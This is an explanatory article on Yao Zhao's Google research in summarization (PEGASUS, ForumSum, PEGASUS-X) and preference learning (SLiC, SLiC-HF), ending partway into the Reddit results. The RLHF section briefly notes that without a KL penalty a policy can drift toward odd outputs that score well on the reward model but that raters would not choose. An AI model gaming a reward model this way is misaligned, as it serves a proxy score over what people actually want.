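# Yao Zhao: research on summarization and preference learning at Google

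## Who Yao Zhao is and the background to the papers

Yao Zhao is a machine learning researcher known for work at Google on automatic summarization and on training language models from human preferences. Zhao shared first authorship of the paper on PEGASUS, a summarization model, and was first author of two later papers on preference learning, SLiC and SLiC-HF. SLiC trains a model to give its better outputs higher probability. SLiC-HF does this using human judgements of which outputs are better, without reinforcement learning.

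Most public information about Zhao's career comes from the affiliations listed on papers. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2019, lists Zhao in the Brain team of Google Research in Mountain View, California, and marks Zhao and Jingqing Zhang of Imperial College London as equal contributors. Liu and Zhao (2020) signed a post on Google's research blog, with the same short title, as software engineers at Google Research. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), the SLiC paper, still lists the Brain team in October 2022, but *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) lists Google DeepMind in May 2023. Every author on both SLiC papers made the same switch, so it looks more like a result of Google merging Brain and DeepMind that spring than a personal move.

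Zhao's position in 2026 is unconfirmed. Zhao's papers with the usual co-authors continue into 2025, but the last had already circulated in February 2024, so its publication date is weak evidence of where Zhao worked in 2025. The only signed post by Zhao to have surfaced is the 2020 one, which is about summarization. No talk, interview or post by Zhao on AI alignment, safety or governance has surfaced.

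### Telling this Yao Zhao from the others

The name Yao Zhao is common enough to cause mix-ups. The Yao Zhao page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists five separate researchers of that name, one of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and leaves about 250 other publications unassigned. The Google papers are among these, along with publications on detecting sika deer and on a classroom game about the flower trade. Subject matter is also an unreliable way to identify the Google researcher's work. An unassigned 2024 paper trains four-legged robots with a version of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm explained below, and a 2025 report on a large language model named Ling also lists a Yao Zhao, but neither has any of the regular Google co-authors.

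The PEGASUS, SLiC and SLiC-HF papers can be linked to the same Yao Zhao because they all print the same Google e-mail address for Zhao and have co-authors in common. Peter J. Liu and Mohammad Saleh are on all three papers, and Misha Khalman is on the last two.

Author pages are of limited help in identifying Yao Zhao's papers. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, once had a *Yao Zhao* page that listed the Google papers together with a 2022 paper on question answering over knowledge graphs, which has entirely different co-authors. A later version of the page keeps the knowledge-graph paper, omits every Google paper and points to other people with similar names.

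The older page also included a paper that may or may not be by the same person. In *Paragraph-level Neural Question Generation with Maxout Pointer and Gated Self-attention Networks*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2018), all at Microsoft AI & Research in Sunnyvale, California, trained a network to write a question whose answer is a given stretch of a passage. Earlier networks did worse with a whole paragraph as input than with a single sentence, partly because of how they copied words from the passage. They added up the scores of all occurrences of a word, so a word frequent in the paragraph tended to repeat in the question, as in "what is an example of a circuit complexity in complexity complexity?" The new network kept only the highest of those scores and let the representation of each word draw on the entire passage. With both changes, it did better with paragraphs than with sentences and raised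 the best BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human-written questions, from 13.9 to 16.3 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

That work is close to Zhao's later research at Google, and the dates would allow a move from Microsoft to Google. But no known profile confirms that the Microsoft and Google authors are the same person.

Zhao's regular co-authors Liu and Saleh were working on summarization before PEGASUS. Google Research's *Mohammad Saleh* page, which lists Saleh as a software engineer at Google Brain, includes a 2018 paper they wrote with others on generating Wikipedia articles by summarizing source documents. Both later worked with Zhao on PEGASUS, SLiC, SLiC-HF and LiPO, a 2025 paper on learning from ranked lists of outputs that also appears on the ACL Anthology's *Peter J. Liu* page. According to *Peter J. Liu*, an entry in the public directory LLMpeople,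 Liu has since left Google DeepMind and co-founded a company named Twenty Labs. The entry is weak evidence because it also ties Liu to a report by the AI company Cohere, possibly through a confusion of names. Khalman was first author of ForumSum (2021), a dataset of internet forum conversations with human-written summaries, which Zhao and Saleh co-authored, and then worked with Zhao on SLiC, SLiC-HF and LiPO.

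### How a model learns to write a summary

The papers mostly concern abstractive summarization, which means writing a summary in new words, as opposed to copying sentences from the source. The models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given an input $x$, say a news article, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the summary. After one token is in place, the model computes probabilities for the next, now from the article plus the token already written, and continues until it produces an end marker. The product of these probabilities is the sequence likelihood of the whole output $y$:

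$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their sequence likelihood is the product, 0.18. Each further token multiplies the likelihood by at most one, so long texts usually have tiny likelihoods even when every token is a sensible choice. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

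Maximum likelihood training needs pairs of an input and a target output. For summarization the target is a reference summary, typically one that a person wrote. Training adjusts the weights to make the references as probable as possible, that is, to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,\, y_{\text{ref}})} \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this to a model pretrained on a large body of text. Pretraining gives the model a general command of language, and SFT teaches it the particular task.

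A long article has many possible summaries, good and bad, but the training data usually contain only one. Training raises the probability of that summary and gives no direct information about which of two others is better. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models trained this way assign high probability to plausible texts, but the probabilities often fail to rank those texts by quality.

The symptom appears in beam search, a standard way of choosing an output. The simplest alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, and it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial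 texts, extends each by every possible next token, and retains only the most probable few. If it kept two partial texts in this example, it would find the better text that starts with B.

A wider beam searches more thoroughly and generally finds outputs of higher likelihood, but output quality gets worse at large beam sizes. The SLiC paper takes this as evidence that ranking outputs by likelihood is wrong.

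### Scoring a summary with ROUGE

For most of the period in which Zhao worked on summarization, researchers usually compared the quality of summaries using ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. Liu and Zhao describe it as a score from 0 to 100 with three common variants: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model's output is "the cat lay on the mat", they share 5 of 6 words, so ROUGE-1 is about 83. Each sentence has five pairs of neighbouring words, and they share three ("the cat", "on the" and "the mat"), so ROUGE-2 is 60. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that is "the cat on the mat", so ROUGE-L is also about 83. When the two texts differ in length, unlike here, the shared fraction of the output differs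 from the shared fraction of the reference, and papers usually report a combination of the two called F1.

The same example shows ROUGE's weakness. "The mat sat on the cat" is nonsense, but it contains all six reference words and four of the five pairs, so it scores 100 on ROUGE-1 and 80 on ROUGE-2, higher than the sensible sentence on both. ROUGE-L does penalize it, with a score of 67. A fair paraphrase such as "a feline rested upon a rug" gets zero on all three. These errors partly average out over thousands of summaries, and ROUGE is useful for tracking progress during development. But Liu and Zhao warned in 2020 that automatic metrics give limited information, for instance about fluency, and they added a test in which people rated summaries without knowing which a human had written.

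A deeper limit is that ROUGE treats the reference as perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out in the SLiC-HF paper that reference summaries often come from web documents and may be neither very good nor in the style readers prefer. Several earlier studies had found that people preferred the summaries of models trained on human feedback to the references. ROUGE gives a summary no credit for improving on its reference and may well penalize it for differing. SFT has the same limit, since it trains the model to reproduce the references.

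### Preference pairs and RLHF

One way to go beyond the references is to ask people which outputs they prefer. A rater reads a document $x$ and picks the better of two summaries of it. The preferred summary $y^+$, the other summary $y^-$, and the document together form a preference pair. The data take this form because raters compare two summaries more reliably than they grade one in isolation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such pairs into a better model in three steps.

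1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on reference outputs. This is ordinary SFT, and it provides a reasonable starting point.
2. Collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. The reward model reads a document and one summary and returns a single number.
3. Let the SFT model write summaries, score them with the reward model, and adjust the SFT model so that its summaries earn higher scores.

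The second step needs a way to get single scores out of comparisons. One common choice is to minimize this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One can read $\sigma$ of the difference as the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$. If both summaries have the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary is ahead by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is behind by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters, so a score means nothing by itself, and what the reward model learns is how summaries of the same document compare.

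For the third step, the RLHF work that Zhao and colleagues later used as a comparison used proximal policy optimization (PPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. PPO samples an output from the policy, obtains its reward, and compares that with the expected reward, which a separate value network estimates. It then raises the probability of tokens in outputs that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in outputs that did worse. "Proximal" refers to a limit in the algorithm that removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in any one round of updates.

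Researchers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, so that the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The reward model only approximates what raters want and is fitted to a limited set of texts, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward odd outputs that score well but that no rater would choose.

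This works, but it takes a lot of memory and time. The value network and the reward model may each be about as large as the policy, and training usually keeps all three in memory for speed, along with a frozen copy of the SFT model for the KL term. The policy must therefore be smaller to fit in a fixed amount of memory. Each round of training also has to wait while the policy generates new samples token by token. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning the system takes niche expertise.

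## Summarization research at Google, 2019 to 2023

Zhao's summarization work at Google began by addressing a shortage of training data. Supervised fine-tuning needs documents paired with good summaries, and outside news such pairs are scarce and expensive to collect. PEGASUS reduces the need for them by first training the model on a similar task that requires only ordinary documents.

### PEGASUS and gap-sentence generation

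Zhang and colleagues call the practice task gap-sentence generation. It has three steps.

1. Score every sentence in a document by its ROUGE-1 overlap with the rest of the document.
2. Remove the top-scoring sentences, about 30% of the total, and put a mask token in the place of each.
3. Train the model to write the missing sentences, joined into one text, from what remains.

A sentence that shares many words with the rest of a document is probably central to it, so the missing sentences together look something like a summary. Zhang and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work better the more closely the pretraining task resembled summarization.

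For a sentence $x_i$ in a document $D$, the score is

$$s_i = \text{ROUGE-1 F1}(x_i,\, D \setminus \{x_i\}) = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared}}{\text{words in } x_i + \text{words in the rest of } D}$$

The denominator is the length of the document, which is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on how many words a sentence shares with the rest. This measure of importance is crude and favours long sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tried picking sentences one at a time to maximise the overlap between the whole chosen set and the remaining text. They tried counting repeated words only once as well, but the simple version did best overall.

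They tested the design on a smaller model with 223 million parameters, or weights, which they fine-tuned on four datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with bullet-point highlights, WikiHow contains instructions, and Reddit TIFU contains informal stories. The ROUGE-2 scores were:

| Pretraining task | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | WikiHow | Reddit TIFU |
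|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 15.03 | 10.53 | 1.94 |
| Masked words only | 14.48 | 17.34 | 13.19 | 3.96 |
| First sentences | 16.12 | 18.78 | 14.79 | 5.78 |
| Random sentences | 16.23 | 18.91 | 15.47 | 6.01 |
| Top-scoring sentences | 16.58 | 18.81 | 15.64 | 6.09 |
| Top-scoring sentences and masked words | 16.21 | 18.70 | 15.29 | 6.16 |

Top-scoring sentences beat random ones on three of the four datasets, by at most 0.35 points. Most of the gain came from training on whole sentences, regardless of which ones were chosen. Choosing the first sentences worked about as well as choosing the top-scoring ones on the two news datasets, where articles tend to open with the main point, but less well on the other two.

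BERT, an earlier Google language model, was pretrained by masking individual words. In PEGASUS, word masking alone did clearly worse than gap sentences, though the comparison is a little unfair because word masking trained only the encoder, which reads the input. The decoder, which writes the output, then had to share the encoder's weights. When Zhang and colleagues combined word masking with gap sentences, it helped during the first 100,000 to 200,000 training steps but limited the model's performance by step 500,000, so they left it out of the final version.

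Removing too few sentences makes the task too easy, while removing too many leaves the model too little text to work from. The researchers tried shares from 15% to 75%. The best was 15% for CNN/DailyMail, 30% for XSum and Reddit TIFU, and 45% for WikiHow. On XSum, ROUGE-2 fell from 16.5 at 30% to 14.2 at 75%. For the full-size model, they selected 45% of sentences but left a fifth of those visible in the input so that the model would also learn to copy.

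### Results and human ratings

The full-size model has 568 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues pretrained one version on C4, a collection of 350 million web pages, and another on HugeNews, 1.5 billion news and news-like articles. They then fine-tuned both on 12 datasets, which also covered scientific papers, patents, e-mails and US congressional bills. The better version matched or beat the best earlier ROUGE results on all 12.

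On XSum, the HugeNews version raised the best ROUGE-2 score from 22.27 to 24.56. The C4 version scored 22.06, so the gain came from the news text and not from gap sentences alone. On CNN/DailyMail, the HugeNews version scored 21.47, close to the 21.55 scored by T5, an earlier Google model with roughly 20 times as many parameters.

PEGASUS also needed few examples for fine-tuning. Its ROUGE-2 score on XSum was 3.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples and 16.4 after 100. With 1,000 examples, it beat earlier records on six of the 12 datasets. Those six did not include XSum or CNN/DailyMail, where competition was strongest. Some of the records were also low. On Reddit TIFU, for example, the previous best ROUGE-2 score was 3.7, and PEGASUS reached 6.9.

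In the blind ratings, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored summaries from 1 to 5. The first round used 100 documents from each of three datasets. The reference summaries averaged 3.0 on XSum, 3.1 on CNN/DailyMail and 3.2 on Reddit TIFU. On the same datasets, the HugeNews version of PEGASUS averaged 3.0, 3.6 and 3.2, and a smaller model without pretraining averaged 2.0, 2.9 and 1.4.

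Zhang and colleagues concluded that PEGASUS had reached human performance on all three datasets, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. They counted a model as matching people unless its ratings were lower at a significance level of 0.01, and with samples this small, that test can miss a real gap. In a second round, with fewer ratings per model, they still counted the fully trained PEGASUS as a match on Reddit TIFU, where it averaged 2.8 and the references averaged 3.3. The references were also a modest standard, since raters scored them near the middle of the scale.

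The model might also have seen the test summaries during pretraining, so Zhang and colleagues searched C4 for those of four datasets. They found substantial overlap only for XSum, where 15 to 20% of the summaries closely matched some web page. Removing those examples changed ROUGE scores by no more than 1%. They also read the closest matches and found that the model's summaries were very different from the references, which suggests that it had not memorized them. But the XSum score of 24.56 came from the version pretrained on HugeNews, and they reported no such check for that corpus. HugeNews covers news sites from 2013 to 2019, and XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017, so overlap is at least as plausible there.

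In their 2020 post, Liu and Zhao included a small test of comprehension. One XSum article names four decommissioned frigates without saying how many there are, and PEGASUS's summary called them "four Royal Navy frigates". Liu and Zhao changed the number of ships in the list to see whether the summary would still give the correct count. It did for two, three, four and five ships, but for six the model wrote "seven". They interpreted this as a limited amount of symbolic reasoning, though five versions of one article are weak evidence.

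The summary of the five-ship version also has an error that they do not mention. The model wrote that there had been no bids for the ships. According to the article, bidders were finalizing their offers, but nobody had submitted a proposal to preserve the ships.

### Invented facts and varied summaries

Shashi Narayan of Google Research led two papers on summaries that depart from the source. In the first, *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Narayan, Zhao and colleagues trained PEGASUS models to write a plan before the summary, listing in order the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. During training, the plan comes from the reference summary. After training, a program can delete anything in the plan that is missing from the article, and the model then writes its summary from the corrected plan. For a story about a football transfer,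 one plan included "Liam Leahy" and "two", for a two-year contract. The article contained neither "Liam" nor "two", so the program deleted them, and the summary gave only the surname.

Most of XSum's 204,000 training summaries included names, dates or numbers that were not in the article, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to add unsupported details. Narayan and colleagues therefore also tried training on only the roughly 62,700 summaries without such additions.

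They rated the results on 50 test articles whose reference summaries contained details missing from the article. Ordinary PEGASUS scored 3.15 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.93 for overall quality. Using both the filtered data and the corrected plans raised these scores to 3.85 and 3.46. But on the full set of such articles, ROUGE-2 fell from 26.3 to 19.4. At least part of that fall must come from the references, which still contained the unsupported details.

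A year later, *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (Narayan, Simões and colleagues, 2022, with Zhao as third author) used the same kind of plan to generate several different summaries of one article. Nucleus sampling, a common way to get variety, draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Each draw can introduce an error, and one sampled summary called the footballer Santi Cazorla "Santi Cazor halibut". Composition Sampling draws only the plan at random, then uses beam search to find a probable summary that fits it.

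On 50 difficult XSum articles, raters gave summaries from Composition Sampling with corrected plans 2.75 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 2.00 for nucleus sampling with PEGASUS. The Composition Sampling summaries were less varied, with a diversity rating of 2.25 compared with 3.11.

### Conversations and long documents

Most summarization research used news articles, which are a poor model for group chats. SAMSum, the main dataset of chat summaries, consists of conversations that linguists made up, three quarters of them between two people. For *ForumSum*, Khalman, Zhao and Saleh (2021) collected 4,058 real conversations from 281 internet forums, averaging nearly seven speakers each, and paid people to summarize them.

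To compare the two datasets, they fine-tuned a PEGASUS model on each and then fine-tuned it again on one of three small collections of other online conversations. The models first fine-tuned on ForumSum had higher ROUGE-2 scores on all three. The largest gain was on support threads about the Ubuntu operating system, 36.8 compared with 30.9, but that test set had only 50 threads. Before the second round of fine-tuning, both models did worse on those threads than plain PEGASUS.

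PEGASUS was also limited in the length of text it could summarize. It is a Transformer, a type of network that compares every input token with every other, so an input 32 times as long needs about 1,024 times as much memory for the comparisons. Jason Phang of New York University, while at Google, led a study of more efficient designs. *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization* (Phang, Zhao and Liu, 2022) introduced the resulting model, PEGASUS-X, which accepts inputs of up to 16,384 tokens.

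PEGASUS-X divides the input into blocks. Each token attends only to its own block and to 128 additional global tokens, which attend to the whole input. The block boundaries shift by half a block in every other layer, so information can pass between neighbouring blocks. Extra pretraining on longer documents further improved the scores.

On GovReport, a dataset of long government reports, PEGASUS-X scored 30.0 on ROUGE-2, against 28.2 for the largest version of LongT5, another Google model with more than five times as many parameters. LongT5 did much better on patents, scoring 66.1 against 47.5. The change also lowered performance on short articles, with ROUGE-2 on XSum falling from 24.6 for PEGASUS to 22.8 for PEGASUS-X.

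### Unfamiliar and noisy inputs

All these scores come from test documents similar to the training documents, but users can submit anything. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Jie Ren led the work, and Zhao was third author.

High perplexity, which means that a model gives its own output low probability per token, did not work as a warning sign for unfamiliar articles. A PEGASUS model fine-tuned on BBC articles had lower perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones. Perplexity scored 0.42 at detecting the unfamiliar articles, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

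Ren and colleagues used the model's embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers by which the network represents a text. They measured how far an embedding $z$ lies from those of the training data, and subtracted its distance from those of general web text:

$$\text{score}(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{in}}(z) - \text{MD}_{0}(z), \qquad \text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding of a collection and $\Sigma$ describes how its embeddings vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. A positive score means the text looks more like the general web than like the training data. This score detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles at 0.96 when applied to the embeddings of the summaries.

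The same score can help determine when a system should withhold its output, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation. Across familiar and unfamiliar documents, ranking summaries by perplexity and the new score together gave a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone. On BBC articles only, the combination did no better than perplexity. At about the same time, Zhao and others published SLiC, which was motivated by a related concern about likelihood, and tested it on PEGASUS models.

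*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to individual sentences. Kundan Krishna of Carnegie Mellon University led the work while at Google. The team inserted lines of code, emojis, web addresses or random sentences into clean documents until half of the text was noise. PEGASUS models lost up to 12 ROUGE-1 points. Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points, and the largest lost 11 on chats mixed with random sentences.

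Some outputs were unrelated to the article. When the noise was code, one model summarized 62 XSum articles as "All images are copyrighted." That sentence was the reference summary for 39 training articles, so the model was apparently repeating phrases it had often seen.

The remedy was to delete any sentence that scored higher than 99% of the sentences in clean documents. This recovered up to 11 points and required no further training. On CNN/DailyMail articles with code, however, two of the three model sizes did worse after the deletions. The team did not test the method on naturally noisy documents.

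### PEGASUS in Google Docs and Google Chat

Google put PEGASUS into two products in 2022. Saleh and Kannan (2022), in *Auto-generated Summaries in Google Docs*, described a feature for business customers that suggests a summary of one or two sentences, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. The model learned poorly from the first fine-tuning data, which mixed many kinds of documents and summaries. The earlier success with 1,000 examples encouraged the team to try a smaller and more consistent set, which gave a better model.

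PEGASUS was also slow to run. Its decoder processes all the earlier tokens in the summary before adding a new one, so the work per token grows with the summary's length. The team used distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model kept a Transformer encoder but used a recurrent decoder, an older design whose memory stays a fixed size. Saleh and Kannan report that it was faster, used less memory and was about as good as the original, but they give no figures.

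The Google Chat feature summarizes unread conversations. *Conversation Summaries in Google Chat* (Saleh and Wang, 2022) describes its model as PEGASUS fine-tuned on ForumSum, which had grown to more than 6,000 conversations, and then distilled in the same way. Users mainly reported summaries that credited a statement or action to the wrong person, or that misrepresented or contradicted the conversation. The team added training data closer to the style of Google Chat and built checks to hold back doubtful summaries.

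Both posts include Zhao in a long list of acknowledged contributors but do not specify what Zhao did. Zhao's documented contribution to the two features is therefore the research behind them, PEGASUS for both and ForumSum for Chat.

### Specialized summarizers and general language models

In August 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that encoder-decoder models such as PEGASUS generally summarized better than decoder-only language models such as GPT. PEGASUS-X scored 30.0 in ROUGE-2 on GovReport, compared with 26.1 for UL2, a general-purpose Google model with 20 billion parameters, although UL2 could process only about 2,000 tokens of each report.

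These comparisons predate ChatGPT and do not show how PEGASUS would compare with the general models of 2026, which can summarize without separate fine-tuning for each kind of document. ROUGE would be a poor way to compare them, because PEGASUS would have the advantage of being fine-tuned to imitate the reference summaries.

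## Training models to rank their own outputs with SLiC and SLiC-HF, 2022 to 2023

SFT models often rank their own summaries poorly. In *BRIO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2022), a team led by Yixin Liu of Yale University measured this in BART, a summarization model similar to PEGASUS. They used BART to generate several candidate summaries for each CNN/DailyMail article, then took the best and the worst by ROUGE. BART assigned the better summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, hardly more often than chance.

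In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar problem using human judgements. Given pairs of summaries from their RLHF models, people chose the one with the higher likelihood under an SFT model half the time or less.

Beam search exposes this fault because a wider beam finds more poor candidates with high likelihood. BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 44.3 with a beam of 4 to 42.8 with a beam of 100. In the SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop for PEGASUS on Reddit TIFU, from 27.8 with greedy decoding to 24.1 with a beam of 20. But on XSum and SAMSum, a beam of 20 did slightly better than greedy decoding, so the effect depends on the dataset.

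BRIO was the direct precursor of SLiC. Liu and colleagues ordered each article's candidate summaries by ROUGE and trained the model to give the better ones higher length-adjusted likelihood. The trained model ranked the best candidate above the worst 79.6% of the time, and wider beams now improved its summaries. BART had copied the phrase "click here" from its training data into 96 test summaries, but the BRIO model never used it.

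### How SLiC works

SLiC adds a third stage of training after pretraining and SFT.

1. The SFT model generates candidates for each input in its training data. Zhao and colleagues mostly used beam search with 15 candidates.
2. A similarity function scores each candidate against the reference.
3. Training continues with a loss that gives the more similar candidates higher sequence likelihood, plus a regularization term that keeps the model close to where it started.

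The similarity function uses the model's internal representations. For each token in a text, the decoder computes a list of numbers that depends on the preceding tokens and the input document. SLiC uses these numbers to find the closest match in the reference for each stretch of the candidate, and vice versa. It averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages with the F1 formula. It repeats this for stretches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens and adds up the results.

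Ordering candidates by internal similarity requires no additional model and avoids training directly on ROUGE, the score that Zhao and colleagues used to evaluate the summaries. It raised the average ROUGE score on four summarization datasets by 3.20%, nearly as much as ordering them by ROUGE itself (3.26%). A version that ignored each token's context raised the average by only 1.64%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four losses for the third step:

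| Loss | Training aim | Average gain in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Put the better of two candidates ahead by a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Margin | Put it ahead by a margin that grows with the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank, as in BRIO | Put a whole list in order, with wider margins between distant ranks | 3.49% |
| Reward | Raise the expected similarity of the list | 3.47% |

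They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them. Rank loss's advantage did not hold on Reddit TIFU, where it had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four losses.

They tried two regularizers, the ordinary SFT loss on the reference and a KL penalty, and both worked equally well. Training without either one still produced about 85% of the gain. That is a little surprising because Liu and colleagues reported that a model trained on BRIO's ranking loss alone could no longer generate text.

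"Calibration" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because SLiC only tries to rank a model's outputs in the right order. A classifier is normally called calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. In the version of the SLiC paper published at the ICLR conference in 2023, Zhao and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend this idea to whole texts.

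### What SLiC improved

Before SLiC, systems relied on several fixes for unreliable likelihoods. One was length normalization, which adjusts a candidate's log-likelihood for its length so that beam search does not favour short texts. Without it, the SFT model's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 44.7 to 39.4. The SLiC model scored about 46.5 with or without normalization.

SLiC also reduced repetition. On Reddit TIFU, 0.90% of the SFT model's summaries repeated a word or phrase back to back, compared with 0.03% for SLiC without length normalization. The beam size did not need careful tuning either. SLiC's ROUGE-1 score on Reddit TIFU stayed at about 30 from greedy decoding to a beam of 20, although Zhao and colleagues describe quality as rising steadily with more candidates.

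For the final tests, Zhao and colleagues trained a PEGASUS model with 2 billion parameters on eight tasks, including question generation and turning structured data into sentences. It matched or beat the best earlier results on all of them. On XSum it scored 27.09 on ROUGE-2, level with the 27.1 of ST-MoE, a Google model with 268 billion parameters. SLiC added only 0.32 points to that score, because the model had already reached 26.77 after SFT. ST-MoE is also a sparse model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the two models differ less in computation than in size.

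SLiC helped more on CNN/DailyMail, where it raised ROUGE-2 from 21.9 to 24.2. BRIO had already reached 23.6 there with a model about one sixth the size.

SLiC also improved small models. On CNN/DailyMail, a 200-million-parameter SLiC model with a beam of 5 scored 22.8 on ROUGE-2, higher than the 2-billion-parameter SFT model at any beam size. On XSum, the larger SFT model remained well ahead.

The benefits for beam search matter less for today's chatbots. Sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Translation systems still use beam search, usually with narrow beams. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested no beam wider than 7, citing earlier evidence that very wide beams do not help.

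### Replacing similarity with human preference

SLiC still treats the reference as the ideal output, and the ICLR version acknowledges that good references are not always available. SLiC-HF removes this dependence by letting human preferences decide which of two candidates is better. Zhao and colleagues kept the rank loss and used the SFT loss for regularization:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

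As before, $x$ is the document, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse summaries, and $P_\theta$ is the sequence likelihood under the model being trained. The margin $\delta$ is the amount by which the better summary's log-likelihood must exceed the worse one's, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a target summary to which the model should keep assigning high probability, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term.

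Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1. Suppose the better summary has a log-likelihood of −12 and the worse one −11.5, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The first term is then 1 + 12 − 11.5 = 1.5, and training raises the likelihood of the better summary relative to the worse one. If the values later reach −11 and −12.5, the sum is 1 + 11 − 12.5 = −0.5, so the first term becomes 0. Once the better summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one, the pair no longer affects training through this term. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), this focuses training on pairs that still fall short of the margin.

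The second term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF but doesn't require a frozen copy of the SFT model. Its target can be the human reference or the model's own best candidate. Both gave similar results, so this stage can work without human references.

Some current software uses the name SLiC-HF for a different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents SLiC-HF as the "hinge" option in TRL, an open-source training library. That version divides each likelihood by its value under a frozen reference model, as DPO does, so unlike the original loss, it needs likelihoods from a second model. It also has no target term.

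### Two ways to get the pairs

The direct variant trains on preference pairs that people have already labelled. Zhao and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected for summaries of Reddit posts. These data are off-policy because the summaries came from OpenAI's models and other sources, so they may look quite unlike what the new model would write.

In the sample-and-rank variant, the SFT model generates candidates, eight per post in most experiments. A second model, trained on the human comparisons, then labels them. Zhao and colleagues tried two types of labeller, each with 11 billion parameters.

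- The ranking model reads a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". To label eight candidates, it runs a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, each of which produces one training pair.
- The reward model reads a post and one summary. It learns to output "Good" for summaries that won their comparison and "Bad" for those that lost, and the probability of "Good" is the score.

The ranking model matched people's preferences in 73.2% of held-out comparisons, and the reward model in 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the ranking model comparing two summaries, as people did, whereas turning comparisons into separate scores adds noise. Another possible cause is that the reward model's training data labelled a good summary "Bad" if it lost to an excellent one. Zhao and colleagues did not test the more usual reward-model loss, which avoids this problem by using the difference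 between two scores.

More recent evidence also favours comparisons, though not conclusively. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small language model whose reinforcement learning first used a reward model that scored single outputs. A further round with one that compared pairs of outputs raised the score on Arena-Hard V2, a chatbot benchmark, from 66.6 to 73.8. Some of that gain may come from the extra training.

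### Results on Reddit posts

All the SLiC-HF experiments used one dataset, Reddit TL;DR, in which people summarize their own posts in a sentence or two. The experiments therefore did not test how well the method works for dialogue or long documents. The main model was a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. In the table, the win rate is the share of posts for which the 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the generated summary above the human reference.

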